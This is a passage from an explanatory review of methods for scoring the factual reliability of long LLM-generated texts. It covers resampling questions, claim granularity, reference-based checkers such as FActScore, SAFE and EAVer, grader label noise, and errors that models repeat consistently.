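The questions account for most of the gain. In an experiment with four of the models on biographies, the support count alone averaged 0.825. Adding the questions raised this to 0.849, and also passing doubt on to later claims raised it to 0.856.

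For GPT-4o, support alone scored 0.732, close to the 0.724 that Bouchard and colleagues obtained for whole-text support with the same model. Combining support with doubt raised the score to 0.748. The published formula multiplies the two, which would give an unsupported claim zero uncertainty, so the experiments presumably combined them differently. The method used about 47% more tokens than the graph method.

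### Ranking claims within a single text

An AUROC for claims from many texts can be high even if the method can't find the errors within any single text. Suppose a biography of a famous person contains nine true claims and one false one, all with a score of 0.9, and a biography of an obscure person contains one true claim and nine false ones, all with a score of 0.2. The AUROC for the 20 claims together is 0.90 because the scores distinguish the famous person from the obscure one, but it is only 0.5 within each biography.

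*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measures AUROC both across texts and within each text. The studies of factual claims above pool claims from many texts, so their results show how well a method would choose claims to check from a large collection. They may overstate how well it would help an editor who has only one text.

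### Tests on newer models

Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and mostly studied scores computed from token probabilities. They used generated tasks with a single correct long answer, such as multiplying matrices or writing code, instead of factual questions, so a program could grade every part of the answer exactly.

These scores often failed to separate correct parts of an answer from incorrect ones when the parts were smallest, such as single numbers in a matrix. They worked better on larger parts, such as whole rows. Reasoning made the answers more accurate but made the scores worse at ranking correct parts above incorrect ones.

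It's unclear how far this applies to facts and to agreement between samples. Both Gemini models that Bouchard and colleagues tested reason by default, and whole-text support still reached AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.76 on biographies the models wrote. But the tests didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so we can't tell whether less reasoning would have improved the scores.

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested uncertainty methods on long answers to questions about images, using models including Qwen3-VL-8B. The methods scored each answer as a whole rather than claim by claim. On a set of 60 questions, the best methods that compared the meanings of sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75, while methods that used token probabilities reached only 0.56. On another set, P(True) reached 0.73 and the best resampling method reached 0.75.

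Meyer and colleagues' check of 100 claims by DeepSeek Flash is closer to the task, but only five of those claims were clearly false. The larger comparisons of claim scores include no models released after 2025.

Lower error rates also make flagged claims less likely to be false, even if the AUROC stays the same. When 28% of claims are false, the method that flags 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones is right about just over half of the claims it flags. At the 4.5% error rate that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking, 1,000 claims would include 45 errors. The method would flag 218 claims, and only 27 of them, about one in eight, would be false.

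## Why does it matter how a text is cut into facts and questions?

Question resampling did well on GPT-4's biographies in a 2024 study but badly on five newer models in a 2026 study. This may be partly because the 2026 study used smaller claims, which were harder to turn into good questions.

### Questions with several right answers

Bouchard and colleagues use the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" to illustrate the difficulty. The obvious question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" But Ryan is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer, so a model that knows her career well could give five different correct answers. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but the question reveals it. Bouchard and colleagues prompted their question-writing model to avoid yes-or-no questions, so it probably produced many like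 the first.

Such questions can push true claims to the bottom of the ranking. If a model named each of Ryan's five professions equally often, two of its answers would match only 20% of the time, compared with 50% if it were evenly split between two birth years for someone else. The well-known profession would look more doubtful than the guessed year.

The results for different ways of comparing answers fit this explanation. Measuring how rarely the answers contradicted one another gave the best AUROC for question resampling in eight of the ten combinations of model and question set. On biographies, it beat exact matching by 0.02 to 0.06. Exact matching treats "comedian" and "writer" as different answers, even though they don't contradict each other, since one person can be both.

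A larger unit can avoid the problem. The sentence "Katherine Ryan was a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer" leads to the question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", which only the full list answers completely. Bouchard and colleagues also tested question resampling on whole sentences. On biographies, its AUROC was 0.02 to 0.07 higher for sentences than for claims with all five models. The AUROC of whole-text support was 0.06 to 0.12 lower for sentences. On science and geography, question resampling did better on sentences than on claims for two models and slightly worse for the other three.

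This supports the explanation only moderately, because the researchers wrote two questions for each sentence but one for each claim, and the extra question could account for some of the gain. Using whole sentences doesn't always solve the problem, either. A model may list three of Ryan's professions in one answer and four in the next, and no single question covers a sentence that gives a birthplace, a job and a prize.

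### What else differed between the two studies

Farquhar and colleagues used units of intermediate size. Their prompt asked for the specific factual propositions in a biography, each as a separate sentence, without requiring the smallest possible pieces. This gave about one proposition, or factoid, for every ten words, assuming six characters per word. Bouchard and colleagues got about one atomic claim for every four words. Bouchard's group suggests that factoids might strike a better balance between good questions and precise scores, but it tested only sentences and atomic claims.

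Methods also differ in how many questions they use for each claim. The 2024 method used six per factoid. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) compared one question per claim with five, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B. Averaging over five questions improved the ranking of claims in all but a few cases.

The two studies also differ in what they compare. For a claim c, the 2026 score is

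score(c) = (1/m) Σⱼ η(a₀, aⱼ),

where a₀ is the first answer to the claim's question, a₁ to aₘ are the other answers, and η measures how well two answers agree. The claim determines the question but doesn't appear in the comparison, so a false claim can get a perfect score if the answers all contradict it in the same way. With exact matching, the average value of this formula is the expected confidence that Tian and colleagues proposed. Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, included the original claim when they computed the entropy.

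This difference might explain some of the poor results, but Bouchard and colleagues didn't test it. A test would need no new samples, because a program could compare the existing answers with the claims.

Bakman and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that comparing answers with the claim helps. In their best strategy, the model writes a new answer to the claim's question. The claim gets that answer's uncertainty score if the two match, and the highest possible uncertainty otherwise. This generally worked better than scoring the claim itself as the answer. But the strategy also replaced the claim's wording with the model's own, so the gain may not come from the comparison alone.

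Methods also differ in whether they show the model the earlier text when it answers a question. Farquhar and colleagues included it, which makes an ambiguous question easier to interpret. *IUQ* leaves it out, because an error in the text may lead the model to give answers that fit the error. In one of its examples, a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and builds a whole biography around the mistake. The model repeats the story in new biographies, but its answers vary when it is asked about the profession separately. Leaving the text out therefore exposes some errors, provided each question makes sense on its own.

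### Sentences, factoids, atomic claims and entities

Smaller units locate an error more precisely but carry less of the context needed to judge it. The table gives the approximate number of words each unit covers in the original text.

| Unit | Size | What a low score points to | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 18 words | A sentence with an error somewhere in it | One false detail makes the whole sentence false |
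| Factoid | 10 words | A statement that may combine related facts | The score may not show which fact is wrong |
| Atomic claim | 4 words | A single piece of information | The claim may be ambiguous, or overlap with others |
| Entity | 1 or 2 words | The doubtful words themselves | The words are neither true nor false without the rest of the sentence |

Sentences are also harder to grade than claims. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade samples of claims and sentences that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already graded. The two models agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims but only 82% to 85% of the sentences. Some of the lower AUROCs for sentences may therefore reflect less reliable labels.

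Splitting a text very finely can omit information or invent it, according to *CLATTER* (2025), which has models break statements down before checking them. Such errors were rare when Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 atomic claims by hand. One claim misstated the original text, and three were missing. Another 13, or 3.2%, were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. A whole-text check may still match such a claim to the right passage, but a question based on it may not make clear whom it is about.

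Overlapping claims are a less obvious problem, because one mistake can make several of them false. The splitting prompt in the same study includes an example that splits one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. Three of the claims are that Collins was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If Collins had held a different post, all three would be false and the sentence would score 5/8, or 63%. Keeping only the most detailed of the three would raise the score to 5/6, or 83%. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes more generally that factuality scores change with the number of claims a text is split into. Two studies can therefore report different accuracy for the same text even when they agree on every fact.

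*TriQua* (2026) tries to keep the units small while preserving their context. It reduces a statement to a three-part core fact and attaches the remaining details as qualifiers. For Collins, the core might be that he was the Command Module Pilot, with the mission and the year as qualifiers. The method is designed for fact-checking, but its structure might also help with question resampling. A question could state the core and ask for one qualifier, as in "On which mission was Michael Collins the Command Module Pilot?"

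The best unit therefore depends on how a method gathers evidence. Atomic claims suit whole-text support, which needs no questions. Factoids seem a better starting point for question resampling, though a direct comparison is still needed.

### Which choices trained the most factual model?

Tian and colleagues compared several versions of their method by training a model with each. Each version scored pairs of texts, and the model learned to prefer the higher-scoring text. They then measured how many of the trained model's claims were correct when it wrote about 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not used in training. All versions used 12 answers per question or entity.

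| Unit | How answers are grouped | Score | Correct claims, biographies | Correct claims, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | Word matching | Entropy | 69.3% | 66.0% |
| Entities | Word matching | Largest-group share | 69.3% | 67.3% |
| Atomic claims | Word matching | Entropy | 81.0% | 71.1% |
| Atomic claims | Word matching | Largest-group share | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Atomic claims | GPT-3.5 | Entropy | 77.8% | 66.1% |
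| Atomic claims | GPT-3.5 | Largest-group share | 79.4% | 66.8% |

On biographies, every version with atomic claims beat both versions with entities by at least eight percentage points. Among the versions with atomic claims, the largest-group share did better than entropy. On medical answers, only atomic claims with word matching and entropy stood out, and the other five versions were within 1.3 points of one another.

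Word matching beat GPT-3.5 in all four comparisons, by 0.5 to 5 points, which was surprising because it can't recognize paraphrases. But some of the gain in accuracy came with shorter lists of facts. With the largest-group share, the model trained using word matching averaged 12.2 correct and 2.6 incorrect claims per biography, compared with 13.7 and 4.2 for the model trained using GPT-3.5's groups.

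Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching makes more consistent errors than GPT-3.5. Suppose two biographies should score 0.70 and 0.66. If word matching lowers both scores by 0.10, the better biography still scores higher. If GPT-3.5 lowers the first by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03, the worse one scores higher, even though both scores are closer to their correct values. They say that word matching consistently underestimates entropy. One would expect it to overestimate entropy, since splitting equivalent answers into separate groups raises it, but the argument works as long as the errors go in the same direction.

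The researchers thought GPT-4 might group answers more reliably but did not test it because of the cost. Their experiment also measures how useful a score is for training, which may differ from how well it finds false claims. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests of error detection, exact matching was usually among the weaker ways to compare answers.

### When a program groups answers wrongly

Farquhar and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small natural language inference model, to group short answers about biographies because it gave a higher AUROC than GPT-3.5 in their preliminary tests. They preferred GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers to single questions.

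A short answer such as "Paris" isn't a statement, so it can't entail that Paris is the capital of France. The program therefore joins each answer to its question before either tool tests for entailment.

Even then, the right grouping depends on how precise an answer needs to be. The published example about BSkyB's launch date shows three answers from Llama 2 70B, one with only the year and two with the full date. If the year-only answer were grouped separately, the entropy would be 0.64 nats out of a possible 1.10. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the distinction probably doesn't matter here, though it would if someone needed the exact day.

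Their relaxed rule for biographies, which needs entailment in only one direction, would put these dates together. But it can also group answers that contradict each other, such as "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998", because both entail "1998". If the program compares each new answer only with the first member of a group, the result depends on the order of the answers. When "1998" comes first, all three answers join one group and the entropy is 0. When it comes last, the two full dates are already in separate groups, so "1998" joins one of them and the entropy is 0.64.

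### Finding the false words themselves

Ideally, an editor would see exactly which words are wrong. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called HalluEntity to test whether token probabilities can identify those words. They started with 157 ChatGPT biographies whose atomic claims already had labels from FActScore. GPT-4o transferred the labels to the words in the text, and the researchers checked and corrected the results.

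For example, one biography says that a man was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejía. The date is right but the place is wrong, so "March 9, 1941" is labeled "true" and "Ramos Mejía" is labeled "false". The dataset contains 18,785 of these units, 15% of them false. All are called entities, although they include ordinary phrases such as "strategic thinking" and even words such as "he" and "on", which count as true.

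Yeh and colleagues tested five scores computed from token probabilities. The table gives the results with Llama-3-8B. The last two columns use the cut-off that best balances them, as measured by F1.

| Score | AUROC | Flagged entities that were false | False entities that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
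| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

The first three were barely better than guessing. The best cut-off for claim-conditioned probability flagged every entity. SAR gives more weight to words whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence. This can fail for names such as "Santa Cruz", because removing either word alone barely changes the meaning.

Focus scores only keywords, such as names and nouns, and gives all other words zero. It also raises a word's uncertainty when the model's attention links it to earlier uncertain words. This helps because false entities became more common as sentences went on, from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six, while plain token probabilities made the later words look safer. But Focus also flags many correct names, and part of its advantage comes from ignoring words such as "he", which are true by definition in this dataset.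 It still had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, which gives less credit for easy true cases, at 0.40 compared with 0.27 for SAR.

These results are weak evidence of how well a model can detect its own errors, because the scores measure how unlikely the text is under a different model. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, while Llama-3-8B and 16 other open models supplied the probabilities. False entities were also hardest to find where they were rare, and each score's best F1 was about 0.2 in biographies with fewer than 10% false entities.

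Yeh and colleagues left out resampling methods because they don't score each word. Tian and colleagues' entity method comes close to doing so by scoring each name separately. Running it on HalluEntity would show whether resampling can locate false names better than token probabilities.

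## How do these scores compare with checking against a reference?

When a good source exists, checking against it usually works better than a reference-free score, but the size of the gap varies. In a 2023 test on well-documented subjects, an entailment model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.79 when it compared passages with Wikipedia and at 0.74 when it compared them with resampled versions. The gap was much larger in another test, which included obscure people. Reference-based checks also make errors, and these affect the evidence on reference-free scores because researchers mostly use these checks to decide which claims count as true.

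### How FActScore works

In the automated version of FActScore, a program splits a biography into sentences and a language model breaks each sentence into atomic claims. A search tool then finds the five passages on the person's Wikipedia page that best match each claim, and another language model uses these passages to label the claim true or false. The text's score is the share of its claims labeled true. A model's overall score is the average over its texts, not counting refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining to write biographies it would likely get wrong.

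Min and colleagues judge a claim by whether a particular source, in this case Wikipedia, supports it. A claim fails if Wikipedia contradicts it or doesn't mention it. A study that takes its labels from FActScore may therefore count some true claims as false.

To test the automated version, the researchers paid freelancers to do the same work by hand on biographies of 183 people. One group corrected the list of claims. A second group, of experienced fact-checkers, marked each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Irrelevant claims, which count against the score, often depend on an earlier mistake. For example, a text may wrongly say that a person appeared in a television show and then describe the show. The texts contained 26 to 41 claims on average, and each cost about $4 to check.

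Two people checked the same claims in a tenth of the texts. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for Perplexity AI, which searches the web before it answers. About 70% of the disagreements were over debatable claims. For instance, Chadwick Boseman produced one music video, but it isn't obvious that this makes him "a producer".

The table compares three automated judges with the human checkers on ChatGPT's biographies. F1 here balances false alarms against unsupported claims the judge misses.

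| Judge | Estimated FActScore | F1 for finding unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Human checkers | 58.3% | – |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 90.1% | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT, with Wikipedia passages | 65.1% | 0.80 |
| Small Llama model, with Wikipedia passages and a second check | 58.7% | 0.71 |

The second check estimates how likely each word of the claim is, given the text of Wikipedia, and the claim passes only if both checks accept it. This combination came within half a percentage point of the human score but was worse than ChatGPT at judging individual claims. Its mistakes went in both directions and cancelled out in the average, whereas ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims. Min and colleagues' headline error rate of less than 2% is also for the average score, so it doesn't mean that 98% of the claim labels are right.

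Retrieval caused most of ChatGPT's mistakes when it had access to Wikipedia. In 70% of a sample of 30 wrong verdicts, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. For example, to reject a claim that an actor appeared in a film, a judge may have to read the whole page and notice that it doesn't mention the film.

### Checking claims with web search

FActScore's method of extracting claims works only for biographies, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced a more general checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). A language model extracts the claims, replaces vague references such as "he" so that each claim makes sense alone, and checks whether each claim is relevant to the question. SAFE searches for evidence with Google. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists its labels as "supported", "irrelevant" and "unsupported".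 Critics have argued that the relevance check discards many verifiable claims and so makes the final score less representative of the text.

SAFE also needs many searches. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 107 per text. They point out that checkers like SAFE treat each claim separately and often retrieve the same pages for related claims.

Zheng and colleagues' own checker, EAVer, is a single model that manages the whole process. It lists the claims, rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low, and groups claims about the same person or thing. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it runs a search for the group, writes a short summary of the evidence and uses the summary to judge all the claims in the group. They trained it on 1,447 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.8, which was given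 the correct labels.

EAVer was compared with earlier checkers on texts with human labels. FIRE keeps searching until it can decide on a claim. VeriScore tries to check only verifiable claims, and VeriFastScore is a faster version that extracts and judges claims together. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a checker can't do well just by accepting every claim.

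| Checker | Searches per text | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |

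EAVer had the highest macro-F1 and used the fewest searches, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. More surprisingly, the large models in the last two rows, which judged the claims from memory, did better overall than all five earlier checkers that search. In 2023, ChatGPT's verdicts from memory were almost useless, so strong models may now be a serious alternative to a poorly designed search.

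However, the comparison grades only claims whose wording resembles a claim on the human list, and the checkers extract claims differently. FActScore's claims matched the list much less often than EAVer's, so FActScore's result depends on a smaller and possibly unusual set of claims.

EAVer also relies partly on the model's own uncertainty. It saves time by not looking up high-confidence claims, but it may therefore never look up a false claim that was given high confidence.

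*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits text into claims only when it has to. It first identifies which people, things and dates a sentence connects. If the connections are simple, it checks the whole sentence, which preserves its context. If they are long or fall into separate groups, it checks each connection and searches again for those it can't settle. On average, it beat SAFE, VeriScore and VeriFastScore across five underlying models. The results aren't directly comparable with EAVer's because they measure verdicts on sentences instead of claims.

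### The same methods with and without Wikipedia

Most comparisons between uncertainty scores and reference checks change the method as well as the evidence, but Manakul and colleagues changed only the evidence. They used the same five methods to compare a GPT-3 passage first with 20 resampled versions and then with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article.

In each cell, the first figure is for the model's own samples and the second is for Wikipedia. The first three columns of results give the area under the precision-recall curve for sentences. Random scores would get 0.73, 0.30 and 0.27 in these columns. The last two columns give the correlation between passage scores and human ratings, using the scores themselves (Pearson) or only their order (Spearman).

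| Method | False sentences | Major errors in partly true passages | Accurate sentences | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.49 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| Question answering | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.59 / 0.54 |
| Word counts | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.41 / 0.31 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.65 / 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.27 |
| Natural language inference | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.80 |
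| Prompting | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.53 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.86 |

A better source helps only if the method can use it. Wikipedia helped the two strongest methods, inference and prompting, but did not consistently help the others. Word counts did much worse with it because a single paragraph contains too few words to show which ones are unusual.

The advantage also depended on the task. With prompting, checking against Wikipedia barely improved the detection of false sentences overall, but it raised the score for detecting major errors from 0.53 to 0.65 in passages that GPT-3 had not entirely made up. The second task is closer to checking a newer model, whose errors are usually scattered among true statements.

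The test made checking against Wikipedia easier by supplying the right article for every passage, so retrieval couldn't fail, but it also limited the methods to the article's opening paragraph. The subjects came from the longest fifth of the articles in the collection, which probably helped the self-check because GPT-3's training data would have included more about them.

Min and colleagues included many less famous people and found a clearer advantage for checking against Wikipedia. They gave the same small Llama model either resampled biographies or retrieved Wikipedia passages and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the model's F1 for finding unsupported claims.

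| Evidence | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Resampled biographies | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia passages and a second check | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Flagging every claim | 0.71 | 0.58 |

On this measure, the self-check did worse than flagging every claim. But it decided each claim by a majority vote over the samples, which is a single fixed cut-off, so the result doesn't show how well the share of votes would have ranked the claims. The judge was also weak, even for 2023. Still, the same judge assessed both kinds of evidence, so Wikipedia's advantage is probably real.

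### What each check misses

A reference can't support a true claim that it omits. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support, all made by ChatGPT about little-known people, then searched the rest of the web. Three were true. One was about a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which her Wikipedia page didn't mention but Google Books listed.

With so small a sample, the real share could be from about 2% to 27%. But omissions from the reference are unlikely to explain most of the low scores for obscure people. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known. If 10% of the rejected claims about the least-known people were true, their score would rise only to about 24%.

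Sources can also contradict themselves. At the time of the study, Wikipedia gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See, so a verdict on either date would have depended on which passage the search tool retrieved.

Resampling needs no source, but it misses errors that the model repeats and gives low scores to true claims that the model gets right only some of the time. The table shows how the two checks would treat typical cases, assuming that retrieval works.

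| Claim | Check against Wikipedia | Resampling score |
|---|---|---|
| True, in Wikipedia, well known to the model | Supported | High |
| True, in Wikipedia, barely known to the model | Supported | Low |
| True, missing from Wikipedia, well known to the model | Not supported | High |
| True, missing from Wikipedia, barely known to the model | Not supported | Low |
| False, and repeated in most samples | Not supported | High |
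| False, and different in each sample | Not supported | Low |

An obscure truth and an invention both get a low resampling score and no support from Wikipedia, so agreement between the two checks doesn't prove that a claim is false. Truths that fail both checks may be common, because a fact that few people have written about is likely to be missing from Wikipedia and rare in the model's training data. An error that the model repeats gets a high resampling score but no support, and so does a well-known fact that Wikipedia omits. An editor who sees this result should look for a second source before deleting the claim.

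### When the grades come from another model

Researchers usually evaluate a reference-free score by how well it predicts the labels from a reference-based check, and a language model often assigns those labels. A reported AUROC therefore reflects errors in the labels as well as errors in the score.

Random labeling errors make good scores look worse. For a set with equal numbers of true and false claims, Amit and colleagues derive the approximate effect:

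measured AUROC ≈ A − ε(2A − 1),

where A is the real AUROC and ε is the share of labels that are wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect score appears to have an AUROC of 0.90, and a score with a real AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74. A useless score stays at 0.50. Because better scores lose more, noisy labels also shrink the differences between methods. If the errors fall on the worst possible claims instead of random ones, 10% of wrong labels can shift the AUROC by up to 0.20.

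Grading errors that correlate with the scores can make a method look better than it is. In an invented set of 100 claims, 60 are true and score 0.9, 20 are false but score 0.9 because the model repeats them consistently, and 20 are false and score 0.3. The true AUROC is 0.75. If the grader makes the same mistakes as the model and marks the repeated errors as true, the measured AUROC is 1.

Access to Wikipedia reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Min and colleagues give the example of a claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, which Wikipedia did not support. The Llama judge accepted the claim whether it relied on memory, resampled biographies or Wikipedia passages, apparently because it associated the name with Nigeria. In such a case, the reference-based label would wrongly confirm the self-check.

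Omissions from Wikipedia can have a similar effect. If a true but obscure claim gets a low resampling score and Wikipedia doesn't mention it, the low score counts as a success in the evaluation.

Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all the texts, including its own, which it might have favored. To test for this one possible source of bias, Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade 400 claims from each of four models. Gemini had marked half of these claims correct and half incorrect.

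Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.78 and 0.84. It was 0.84 both for claims written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and for those written by GPT-4o, so there was no sign that Gemini was biased toward its own claims. For sentences, kappa was lower, between 0.63 and 0.70. The human annotators in Manakul and colleagues' study reached 0.75 when judging whether sentences were accurate, though on different texts.

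This makes self-preference an unlikely explanation for the results, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. Both graders are language models that judged the claims against Wikipedia, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake they share or a fact that Wikipedia omits. Having people regrade some of the claims with other sources would test for both.

Label errors matter more as models become more accurate. In the earlier example, a model makes 1,000 claims, 45 of them false. If a grader catches every false claim but also rejects 5% of the true ones, it labels 93 claims as false, and 48 of those are actually true. A score with a real AUROC of 0.80 would then appear to have an AUROC of about 0.65, assuming that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the scores. The same grader would lower the measured AUROC far less on GPT-3's texts from 2023, in which most sentences contained an error.

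### Tasks with one correct answer

Amit and colleagues avoid graders with their generated tasks, which make up a benchmark called SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target). They presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Besides multiplying matrices, models predict a program's output, write the complementary strand of a DNA sequence or list every animal in a passage in order.

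Confidence scores ranked the smallest parts poorly, and a grader's mistakes can't explain this because nobody has to judge the answers. Within a single answer, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many of the models. Scores based on token probabilities ranked the parts better than the models' stated confidence did.

Fixed answers also let researchers test how one error leads to another. In the DNA task, each letter of the correct output depends only on the input, so editing the earlier output doesn't change what should come next. Amit and colleagues introduced errors into the earlier output or corrected existing ones, then had the model continue. Introducing errors made the next part less likely to be correct, and this effect was larger than the improvement from corrections. The effect of earlier errors is harder to isolate in a biography, where a later claim may be false because it logically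 depends on an earlier false one.

The labels are exact but strict. A program compares answers position by position, so if a model leaves out one animal, every later animal on its list may count as wrong. When the researchers allowed for such shifts, measured accuracy rose, especially on logic problems. They kept the strict rule because the order is part of the task.

SALT is less informative about real-world facts. The prompt contains nearly everything a model needs, so most errors come from faulty calculation, reasoning or attention rather than gaps in its knowledge. The model also can't choose which facts to include, so the benchmark can't test how to treat a claim that other answers omit. Amit and colleagues didn't test resampling on SALT, so their results don't show whether measuring agreement between samples would reveal the errors.

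Ranking the confidence scores by AUROC gave fairly similar results on SALT and on AIME, a mathematics competition, with a correlation of 0.68 when SALT graded whole lines. The SALT ranking agreed weakly with the one on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. A method that works on SALT may therefore fail on biographies, and vice versa.

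## When is a model consistent and still wrong?

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to find confabulations, which are false statements that change from one sample to the next, and not errors that a model repeats. They say repeated errors may come from learned misconceptions, systematic faults in reasoning, or training that rewards misleading answers.

Suppose a model writes that Napoleon was unusually short. This is a common misconception; he was roughly average height for his time. A program asks how tall he was compared with other Frenchmen of his day, and the model answers "shorter" 20 times out of 20. It also mentions that he was short in all ten new biographies it writes. The largest-group share, the agreement with the claim and the whole-text support are all 1.00, and the semantic entropy is 0. The true claim that Napoleon was born in Corsica would get the same scores,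 so no cut-off could separate the two claims, and drawing more samples wouldn't help.

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues concluded from indirect evidence that confabulations were a principal kind of error. Semantic entropy ranked answers better than a classifier trained on truth labels, even though such a classifier can in principle learn to spot other kinds of error too. However, the classifier may have been weak. Later studies have counted repeated errors directly.

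### How common are repeated errors?

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 15 more answers to each question that a model had answered wrongly, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Resampling would therefore miss a larger share of the larger models' errors. However, the sampling temperature was only 0.5, and some of the self-consistent errors would probably have varied at temperature 1.

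The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions, first when the test includes only the varying errors and then when it includes only the self-consistent ones.

| Method | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states and truth labels | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

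The result for semantic entropy is nearly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues used agreement between samples to select the errors. If every error has an entropy of 0 and so do 70% of the right answers, the AUROC is half of 0.70, or 0.35. The other rows are more informative because their methods don't compare samples. Those methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, though P(True) and the classifier kept some ability to detect them.

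Part of the problem may come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 22,267 factual questions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each was tested in a base version and an assistant version. An error counted as confident if the average probability of the answer's tokens was at least 95%. The base versions made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the assistants made between 560 and 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many. The chat format accounts for some of this increase, but in a separate test with the plain prompts used for base models, three assistants still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions.

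When the researchers resampled the assistants' confident errors, 68.4% came back as the same wrong answer. They also tried five remedies that don't change the model, including a vote among samples. These removed at most about 8% of the confident errors when no more than 3% of the correct answers could be lost.

Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on assistants. This drop can't be a general effect of assistant training, because Farquhar and colleagues obtained 0.78 to 0.81 with assistants from three model families. Huang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, which makes repetition more likely and may explain part of the difference.

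Newer commercial models repeat errors too. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5.4, on seven kinds of task. All the samples for a question fell into a single group for 39% of the wrong answers on ambiguous trivia questions and 99% of those on financial summaries. On GPT-5.4's answers, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, depending on the task.

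These figures probably overstate how consistent the models were. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations instead of by entailment, and two summaries that differ in a single figure can have almost identical representations. On GPT-5.4's financial summaries, standard semantic entropy scored 0.49, while a variant that used the same similarities without grouping the answers scored 0.75, so the answers must have differed in ways that the grouping hid.

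Token probabilities helped with some errors where all the samples fell into one group. On six of the seven tasks, the median uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But depending on the task, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers looked more certain than a typical right answer.

### Confident errors about known facts

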